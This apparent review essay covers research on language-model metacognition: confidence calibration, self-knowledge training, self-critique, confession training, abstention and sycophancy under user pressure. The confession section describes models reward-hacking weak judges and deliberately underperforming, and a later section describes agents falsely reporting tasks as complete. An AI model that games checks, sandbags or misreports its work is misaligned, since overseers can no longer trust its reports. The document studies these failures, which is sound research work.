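H is the share of the model's correct answers that it claims to know, and F is the share of its wrong answers that it claims to know. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. If the model simply claims to know more answers, H and F rise together and d′ stays roughly the same. A d′ of 0 means its claims carry no information about whether its answers are correct, and a d′ of about 1 is moderate.

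### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They then rewarded the two replies jointly:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

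If the reward had depended only on agreement between the two replies, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. Under the joint reward, that policy earns 1 per question, while a model that knows the answer and says so earns 2. If the model's chance of being right is p, claiming to know earns 2p on average and claiming ignorance earns 1. Claiming to know therefore earns more only when p is above one half.

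Park and colleagues trained the models with an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and scored every copy on the paired questions. They then moved the original weights in the directions that had scored well:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σ F̂ᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, F̂ᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, N is the number of copies and α is the step size. Repeating this update gradually improves the model without computing gradients.

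Before training, Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know the answer to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.29. After training, those figures were about 71% and 31%, and d′ was 1.02. Across five small open models, d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after it. OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 without this training.

Keeping the two questions in separate conversations stops the model from endorsing an answer it has just given. Park and colleagues also tested a format not used in training, a single prompt that let the model reply "I don't know". The 3B model's choice to answer or decline matched what it knew in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

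They also tested whether the models were judging questions by how familiar they looked. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B a set of invented facts, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia only. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the trained model answered 51.1% of these questions correctly, and its claims about its knowledge matched its results 49.0% of the time, almost exactly what it would have scored by denying knowledge every time. The d′ of 0.65 must therefore come from very few claims to know an answer. The models may still have learned partly which kinds of trivia question they tend to get wrong, which is useful but doesn't require checking whether a particular fact is stored.

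### Matching stated confidence to consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state how confident they are in each sentence they write. To estimate the model's real confidence, they sampled several answers to the same question and measured how consistently those answers supported the sentence. A stated confidence counts as faithful if it is close to this estimate.

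The model also has to predict what share of its stated confidences are faithful. If the true share is F and the prediction is P, the quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When an answer's reward for faithfulness is above the average for its group, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose the advantage is 0.2 and eight out of ten confidences are faithful, so F = 0.8. A model that predicts 0.8 gets Z = 1 and an advantage of 0.4. A model that predicts 0.3 gets Z = 0.75 and an advantage of 0.35. Even a poor prediction results in most of the bonus, so part of the method's benefit may come simply from reinforcing faithful answers more strongly.

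The added feedback made both models more faithful. On a scale where 1 is perfectly faithful, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.54 across ten sets of questions before training, 0.51 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the added feedback. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.60 before training, 0.77 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the added feedback. The reinforcement learning used 2,000 questions from a single dataset, so the skill carried over to other subjects.

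A model can't earn this reward just by hedging on everything, because hedging is unfaithful when its answers are consistent. But it could earn the reward by giving more consistent answers, right or wrong, and sounding certain. Liu and colleagues included separate rewards for correct answers and for confidence that tracks accuracy, which should discourage this.

But faithful confidence can't reveal a firmly held error. Slocum and colleagues' cake model would probably answer 450°F nearly every time, so it could faithfully report high confidence in that answer. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment on this task is not broad metacognitive awareness.

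### Practising criticism

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models improved little when told to criticise and revise their own answers. The accuracy of two such models on competition mathematics problems rose by 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points.

To address this, Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 1,730 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Some of the examples were ordinary solutions. For the others, a stronger model produced a solution, then wrote a critique after being told whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, it also wrote a corrected solution, and Xu and colleagues kept the example only if the correction matched the known answer. The trained model criticises its own answer, revises it, and repeats this until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit.

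Training with critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 51.1% to 61.9%. Fine-tuning on the same problems without critiques raised it only to 53.9%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored 57.3% with no rounds of criticism and about 66% with three. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 72.1% to 77.7% with no rounds of criticism, and criticism added only about two more points.

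These results are hard to fake, because a critique that only sounds thorough won't raise the score on final answers. But during training the model imitated critiques from a stronger model that had information about whether the answer was right. It may therefore have learned better ways to check a solution without learning to detect its own internal signals of error.

### Training models to confess

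OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for reporting its own violations. Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After answering, the model writes a second text that lists what a good answer should have done, says whether its answer did those things, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty. If the model admits to cheating, it keeps the reward it earned by cheating.

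A model could also try to deceive the judge of its confession, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If the model denies cheating in its confession, it might also fool the judge half the time. But it can instead point to exactly what it did, and if the judge can verify such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating has the higher expected reward.

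One test of this used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but its accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

In a later training run, the model became much more likely to confess that a violation had made its answer fail. Its confessions changed little when there had been no violation, so it had not just learned to confess to everything. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which models deliberately underperform to avoid a stated consequence. In most of those confessions, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for doing so.

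Confession training changes what the model reports, but Barak and colleagues say it doesn't prevent misbehaviour. They also found that models are more likely to fail to confess when confused than when they have broken a rule on purpose. A model that sincerely accepts a false claim has no violation to report. So confessions may be good for exposing a gap between what a model represents and what it asserts, but they are a poor way to find false beliefs.

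### When reasoning training makes models worse at declining

Ordinary training can work against self-monitoring. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out an essential fact. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight.

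Two reasoning models declined questions that don't allow a definite answer 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They were worse at this even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. In another family of models, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation mostly made the models decline more often, and reinforcement learning on checked answers then made them decline less often. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite answers encourages models to give them even when the question doesn't allow one.

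*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything essential was missing. This improved correct abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer.

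Li and Gu needed even less training. They told a frozen copy of the model to decline if a question was unanswerable, then trained the original to match the copy's next-token probabilities without that instruction. Ten updates on the payphone problem alone increased how often Qwen3 4B correctly declined from 47.0% to 86.1%, including on questions about history and graduate-level science. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored had no such effect.

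Training changed how readily the model declined questions more than how well it recognised unanswerable ones. Li and Gu's probes detected missing premises about equally well before and after training. The model also began to decline 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. If we count declining an unanswerable question as a hit, d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question, is about 2.9 after training, compared with 3.2 for the untrained model with the instruction in its prompt. These estimates are rough because they depend on a handful of wrongly declined questions, but they show no improvement.

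Greater readiness was the right remedy for this model because it was not acting on a strong signal. The same remedy works badly when the signal is weak, as in *DeclineCraft*. Unlike a missing fact, a missing premise is visible in the question.

### Whether scale is enough

A stronger position is that all these methods are unnecessary, and that metacognitive training is a temporary fix for weak models. Larger models that reason for longer might learn to monitor themselves without special training. Developers can also have a model generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check.

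Some evidence supports this view. Park and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models had better self-knowledge before any special training, with d′ rising from 0.20 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.64 at 7 billion. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a study in which GPT-5 could explain how it weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, while the earlier GPT-4o could not. Generating and checking answers also works very well when a program can do the checking, as in SOFAI-LM's results on graph colouring.

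Defenders of special training can reply that most questions have no such program. If the model has to check its own answers, the method depends on how well the model recognises its errors, and reasoning doesn't reliably improve that ability. According to the survey, reasoning models predict their own success no better than other models do, and long reasoning can make self-assessment worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often it declined unanswerable questions.

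Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so it can't rule out that scale will eventually be enough. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better self-knowledge. In Park and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the trivia questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 50%, yet their d′ scores were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.64. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, since the few questions a strong model gets wrong may be those where its errors are hardest to recognise.

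## Whether models change their answers because of evidence or pressure

If post-training has only taught a model to say agreeable things, a user's bare objection should make it drop its answer nearly as often as a good argument would, however sure it was. If the model is revising a belief, it should change its answer more often when the user gives better reasons, and less often when it was already sure. We can't tell these cases apart just by counting changed answers, so the useful experiments vary either how sure the model is or how good the reasons are.

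### Firmness and push

A model may keep its answer because a suggestion hardly affected it, or because it was so sure that even a large effect wasn't enough. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these using the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. If a is the model's own answer and x is the option that someone suggests, then

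firmness = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = firmness before the suggestion − firmness after it

The push and the firmness are both log-odds, meaning logarithms of a ratio of probabilities. The suggested option can replace the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.20, so its firmness is log(0.60/0.20) ≈ 1.10. After a user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.30 and 0.50, and firmness falls to log(0.30/0.50) ≈ −0.51. The push was about 1.61, enough to change the answer. A push of this size divides any starting odds by five. A model that starts at 0.95 against 0.02 has odds of 47.5 to 1, and the same push reduces them to 9.5 to 1, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion affected it just as much.

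Yao and colleagues measured this in 13 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, made up of five base models and versions trained from them. Post-training made the typical margin by which models preferred their own answers two to twenty times as large, while accuracy mostly changed by a few percentage points. When a suggestion came with the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models, mainly because they started with a larger margin. The larger margin makes them less likely to accept corrections to wrong answers as well as bad suggestions.

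### Claims in a prompt and objections in a conversation

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, giving B a higher probability when the line "I think the answer is B" came before the question. The base models also shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, and in 196 of 200 cases the difference went in the same direction in the released model as in its base model. Post-training mostly made the differences larger. Some of the shift towards B isn't deference, since merely noting that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

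The results were different when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be compared, out of four, mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always did so on the fifth of questions where they were firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. In the Tülu 3 lineage, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after that, whereas in OLMo 2 they gave way more with each stage.

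Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. The sentence "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because firmly held answers should have survived more often if the reply had worked as evidence. Qwen2.5 Instruct is an exception, so post-training doesn't have to produce compliance. It changed nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and it changed fewer of those than its base model did.

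The models in these tests were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. One base model also abandoned about half its answers when the user named an alternative, so the difference between base and post-trained models is less clear than the results for objections without an alternative suggest.

### Which stage is responsible

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, and wrote the model's first verdict for it. A user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the opposite opinion than after the neutral remark.

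In most lineages, models already gave way like this before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pre-training, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data that contained instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. The measure typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

Part of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues probably comes from the planted verdicts. A model has better reason to give up an answer that someone else wrote, and that may be wrong, than to give up its own correct answer. Developers also now put instructions and conversations into the last part of pre-training, so "base model" no longer means a model that has seen only ordinary text.

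Huang and Cai found that post-training plays a clearer role in determining which questions a model gives way on, and these can be quite different even for two models that give way equally often. They predicted these questions for Tülu 3 8B from how other checkpoints behaved. Using Tülu's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the error left after accounting for how the checkpoint answered without pressure, while using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%.

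*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model lineages by rebutting their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
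| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Here the base models changed their answers most under rebuttal. The rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, so the base models may have been responding to what looked like evidence, which was absent from Yao and colleagues' bare objection. Base models also produced many malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable even after filtering.

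Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Across all three tests and all three models, preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that the usual explanation, which blames preference training, is mostly wrong for these models. That seems right for Tülu 3, where Yao and colleagues also found that preference optimisation made the model give way less. But many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning came from other models that had already been through preference training, so that earlier training may still be indirectly responsible.

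### How preference training could amplify agreement

The usual explanation does describe a real mechanism. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked it out in three steps. Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and training then makes high-reward answers more common. In an idealised form of the last step, the trained model's probability for an answer y is

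π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the learned reward, and β is how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model endorses it 20% of the time and corrects it 80%. Raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. In the standard reward model, this gives the endorsement an advantage of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If β, the strength of training, is 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsing the claim by 1.5, and the rate rises from 20% to 27%. If β is 3, it multiplies them by 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and the rate rises to 46%. If raters preferred the endorsement in only 40% of comparisons, training with β at 3 would instead cut the rate to 7%. A small bias among raters can therefore greatly raise or lower how often the model endorses false claims.

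To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained one, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a mistake. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41, just enough to cancel the raters' bias. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

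OLMo 3 seems to have become more sycophantic in a different way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which the model gave up correct answers rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Yet the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (about 6% of each), and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

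Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. For about half the data, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. DPO trains a model to become more like the writer of the preferred answers and less like the writer of the rejected ones, apparently even in ways that can't be seen in any single answer. Training on this half of the data alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

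Removing suspicious examples doesn't solve the problem. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs with little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. The swapped labels strongly support Blank and colleagues' account, at least in this model. In both accounts, training makes the model more agreeable without teaching it that users are usually right, which would give it a reason to agree.

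### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

Even a model that responds to evidence may give it the wrong weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model what another language model had answered and how often that adviser was right, having invented the adviser so that they could control both. In half the cases, they hid the model's first answer from it.

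Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its earlier choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the choice was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. The model wasn't merely copying what it saw, since in a simpler task where the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one, it usually corrected the error. But seeing its own answer made the model more confident without giving it any new information.

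Opposing advice had too much effect in the other direction. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its earlier answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would require. A drop that large would take the model in our example down to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

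Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, but it also gave weight to worthless advice. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above about 0.77. GPT-4o showed the same two biases. A model may therefore be too reluctant to change its answer when a user simply asks it to look again, and may change it without good reason when the user disagrees.

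### Telling good criticism from bad

Most tests of sycophancy include only bad objections, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (Barnes, 2026) also includes good ones. Models received a valid critique identifying the error when they answered wrongly, and an invalid critique claiming a nonexistent error when they answered correctly. Revising after a valid critique counts as a hit, and revising after an invalid one counts as a false alarm. The d′ for critiques is calculated like the one for self-knowledge, by converting the hit and false-alarm rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first.

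Suppose one model revises its answer after 80% of valid critiques (its hit rate) and 60% of invalid ones (its false-alarm rate). Its d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 ≈ 0.59. A second model has rates of 70% and 10%, so its d′ is 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.81. If half the critiques are valid, the first model revises 70% of its answers and the second revises 40%, but the second responds correctly to 80% of critiques, compared with 60% for the first.

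Barnes tested six models on 969 questions about science and common sense, with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Revises after valid critique | Revises after invalid critique | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 99% | 82% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99% | 87% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96% | 52% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 36% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 93% | 38% | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64% | 10% | 1.64 |

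All six models revised their answers more often after valid critiques than after invalid ones. The last model had by far the fewest false alarms, but its d′ was unremarkable because it also rejected many valid critiques. It would have ranked first if the models had been judged only on resisting invalid critiques.

These scores probably overstate how well the models judged the critiques. Valid critiques always followed wrong answers and invalid ones always followed right answers, and models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. A model that ignored the content of a critique and changed its answer whenever it felt unsure would still have a positive d′. Confidence clearly affected Qwen3.5 9B, which changed 22% of its more confident answers and 51% of its less confident ones after invalid critiques. But the content of the critiques also mattered. In an earlier comparison on one model, critiques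 built from a fixed template gave a d′ of 0.3, while specific ones gave 1.2 on the same questions.

Barnes then left the critiques unchanged and added the verdict of a panel of reviewers. When the panel voted five to two against the critique's correct implication, Qwen3.5 9B's d′ fell from 1.53 to −0.10, and it accepted 51% of valid critiques and 55% of invalid ones. Gemma 4 26B-A4B kept some sensitivity, with its d′ falling from 1.48 to 0.60. A majority of reviewers is some evidence, so giving it weight might be reasonable, but Qwen no longer distinguished valid critiques from invalid ones even though it still had their full text.

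Too much resistance is a problem for other models as well. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, rejected 60% of valid claims about associations. Chang also describes cases in which a model disputes a user's hint in its written reasoning and then adopts it in its final answer. This looks like a change in what the model says rather than what it believes, though the written reasoning may not reflect its beliefs either.

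In Chang's remedy, a second model, which isn't given the correct answer, checks whether the first model's answer follows from its reasoning. This improved results, which Chang takes as a sign that the models often had the right analysis and failed to state it. However, after a failed check the system also adds an instruction to be highly sceptical and ignore the user's hints, which may account for some of the improvement.

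### When giving way is reasonable

Someone who isn't sure of an answer has good reason to listen to a person who disagrees. Social psychologists call this informational influence, and contrast it with normative influence, in which people go along with others to avoid conflict. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that only normative influence should count as sycophancy, but that researchers often include informational influence too.

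To separate them, they asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. If every attempt gives the same answer, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. The researchers then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong, and recorded how often it switched.

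The models generally switched answers more often when they had been uncertain. On economics questions, they switched in 10.1% of cases when H was 0 and in 37.6% when it was higher. The corresponding rates were 7.0% and 77.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.5% and 21.9% for GPT-5.4. Attributing the new option to an expert made Mistral's and Qwen's models more likely to switch even when they were certain. In GPT-5.4, the attribution mainly had an effect when the model was uncertain, which is closer to what we would want.

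This is a fair correction to studies that treat every change as flattery, and it fits Qwen2.5 Instruct's behaviour in Yao and colleagues' tests, but it explains less of the problem than the title suggests. Leaving out the uncertain cases lowered the average switching rate only from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics questions and from 31.3% to 29.0% on medical diagnosis. Models that had given the same diagnosis every time still abandoned it more than a quarter of the time. Because the new option was always wrong, the test can't show whether uncertain models would have followed correct suggestions more readily than wrong ones.

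### Twenty turns of pressure

Some beliefs should survive an argument you can't answer. For example, few people would conclude that the Earth might be flat because they failed to refute a clever sceptic. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models protect such beliefs, using five claims: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user contradicted each claim, then kept up the pressure for 20 turns.

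None of the pressure included evidence about the claim. Some of it appealed to friendship or trust, and some of it was philosophical. The philosophical pressure involved pointing out that the model had never checked its sources and that its confidence came only from its training data, then using any concession against the original claim. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

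Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Every model eventually gave way on every claim. The earlier models often yielded to appeals to friendship. Successors such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted these much better, sometimes pointing out the manipulation, but they still yielded to philosophical arguments about knowledge, first conceding the abstract point and then applying it to the particular fact. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated basic facts as positions in a debate and defended them only while they had a reply.

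The standard was strict, because each model had five 20-turn conversations about each claim, and giving way once in those 100 turns counted as failure. Suspending judgement about the Moon landing after a long discussion of scepticism is also a much smaller failure than asserting that it was fake. Nobody tested people with the same script. The experiment also didn't compare these claims with less important ones, so it can't show whether models protect basic facts more than trivial ones. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted usually survived a debate, but it lasted only four turns.

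It is also unclear what the models believed when they gave in. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, then described a Sun that circles overhead like a lamp. It may have adopted a new belief and worked out the consequences, or it may have made up a story to please a user who had asked for its trust. Sokol and colleagues discouraged pretence in their prompts and excluded answers that the model presented as hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so.

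## Whether noticing an error leads to correcting it

Supporters of metacognition want a system to find and fix its own wrong answers, as well as keep its right ones under pressure. For a system to find and fix an error, something inside it must differ between its right and wrong answers (the signal), that difference must change how the system behaves (the action), and the new answer must be better than the old one (the improvement). Usually the system should also say that something is wrong (the report), although it could act on a doubt without mentioning it.

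The success rates at each step multiply. If the signal detects 80% of errors, the system acts on 60% of those, and half of its repairs work, it corrects only 24% of its errors. That figure doesn't account for any right answers it changes to wrong ones.

The remedy depends on which step fails. If a model has no signal that it has made an error, a monitor built from the same model has little information to use. If it has a signal but does not act on it, a separate controller or further training might be enough. If its corrections fail, the system probably needs new information.

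### How good the signal is

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured the average log-probability per token that four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to their own answers. Cacioli sorted each model's answers to 5,000 trivia questions into quarters by this average. In both the post-trained and base versions of Llama 3 8B, answers with higher averages were more often right. From the lowest quarter to the highest, the post-trained version got 18%, 40%, 67% and 93% right, and the base version got 6%, 29%, 54% and 82% right.

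Comparing the two signals is harder because the models also differ in accuracy. Psychologists have a measure for this, called the M-ratio. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. It says "true" to 69% of the true statements and 31% of the false ones, so its d′, or sensitivity, is about 1. It also marks some of its judgements as confident. If it used all the evidence behind its judgements and marked 45% of the right ones as confident, it would mark about 22% of the wrong ones. But suppose it marks 33% of them. An ideal judge with a d′ of only 0.5 would produce that pattern, so we say that the model's meta-d′ is 0.5. Then

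M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 would mean the model's confidence reflected all the information available. It also notes that researchers now dispute whether the ratio is independent of how good a system is at the task and how confident it is in general.

Cacioli first reported M-ratios of 1.05 for the base Llama and 0.98 for the post-trained one, a difference well within the margin of error. In a July 2026 revision, Cacioli dropped the M-ratio as invalid for open-ended questions. Such questions, like who wrote a novel, don't present two kinds of case to tell apart, as true and false statements do. The first version had calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how well the same log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, so the M-ratio largely compared the signal with itself.

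The revision instead measures how much information the signal gives about whether an answer is right, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. On the trivia questions, the base model scored 0.300 and the post-trained model 0.263. On a second set of questions, taken from real search queries, the base model scored 0.145 and the post-trained model 0.157. In this one pair of fairly old models, post-training had no consistent effect on the signal.

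### What the model reports

Most users can't see token probabilities, so they rely on the confidence stated in a model's output, which is a coarse guide. Cacioli cites a study by Yuyang Dai in which more than 78% of models' confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

A model's written reasoning might reveal more. Herd relied on a comparison between models and people thinking aloud by Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They have since expanded the comparison from 54 human recordings to 1,346, covering 30 problems that 15 models also solved. GPT-4.1 labelled each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts.

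In the new data, after adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements, including checking, appear more often in the models' reasoning than in people's. Models and people differ more clearly when they get the answer wrong. People who failed gave 25% of their reasoning to metacognition, compared with 17% for those who succeeded, partly because they said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." When models failed, they spent a 71% smaller share of their reasoning on checking steps and a 44% smaller share on judging their overall progress.

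Human reasoning was also much less coherent when it failed than when it succeeded, while the models' reasoning was almost equally coherent in both cases. A person or program reading a model's reasoning would therefore get less warning that it was going wrong. These are correlations, and the type of problem may explain some of the drop in checking, because models generally check less on loosely defined problems.

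In another 2026 study, Natalie Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. We can't tell from such a report which step failed. Suppose an agent reports that it deleted a file, but the command failed. The model may have had no signal of the failure because the error message never reached it, or it may have received the message and still said the file was gone. The log of the run would show which of these happened, and a program that listed the folder's contents would reveal the false report in either case.

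Designers often add a loop in which the agent reflects on a failure and tries again. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, point out that these loops usually revise a single answer and do not monitor the whole run. An agent could fix one failed command this way and still finish without checking that it had done what the user asked.

### Two games that need no report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by borrowing from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a hard trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman had already tested 17 models without a teammate, so he knew which questions each tended to get wrong.

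A model could do fairly well by judging questions from their topic or length, without using any internal signal. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing the effect of such features. The highest partial correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game was 0.3. Squaring this gives 0.09, so correctness accounted for at most 9% of the variation that the other features left unexplained.

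That test penalises models whose signal is poor. A fairer test measures whether a model delegated when its own probabilities had been spread across several options. The best model reached a partial correlation of nearly 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation. So some models act on something like their own uncertainty, but only weakly.

Several models also relied on misleading clues, such as delegating more often when a question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

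Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models answered too many questions themselves in all but one comparison. Ackerman suspects that post-training caused this. If so, it made the models less likely to delegate without necessarily affecting their ability to recognise questions they would get wrong.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it. Any change in a prompt's wording can alter the answer, so Ackerman compares the results with those from a version in which the model is told only that its earlier answer was lost.

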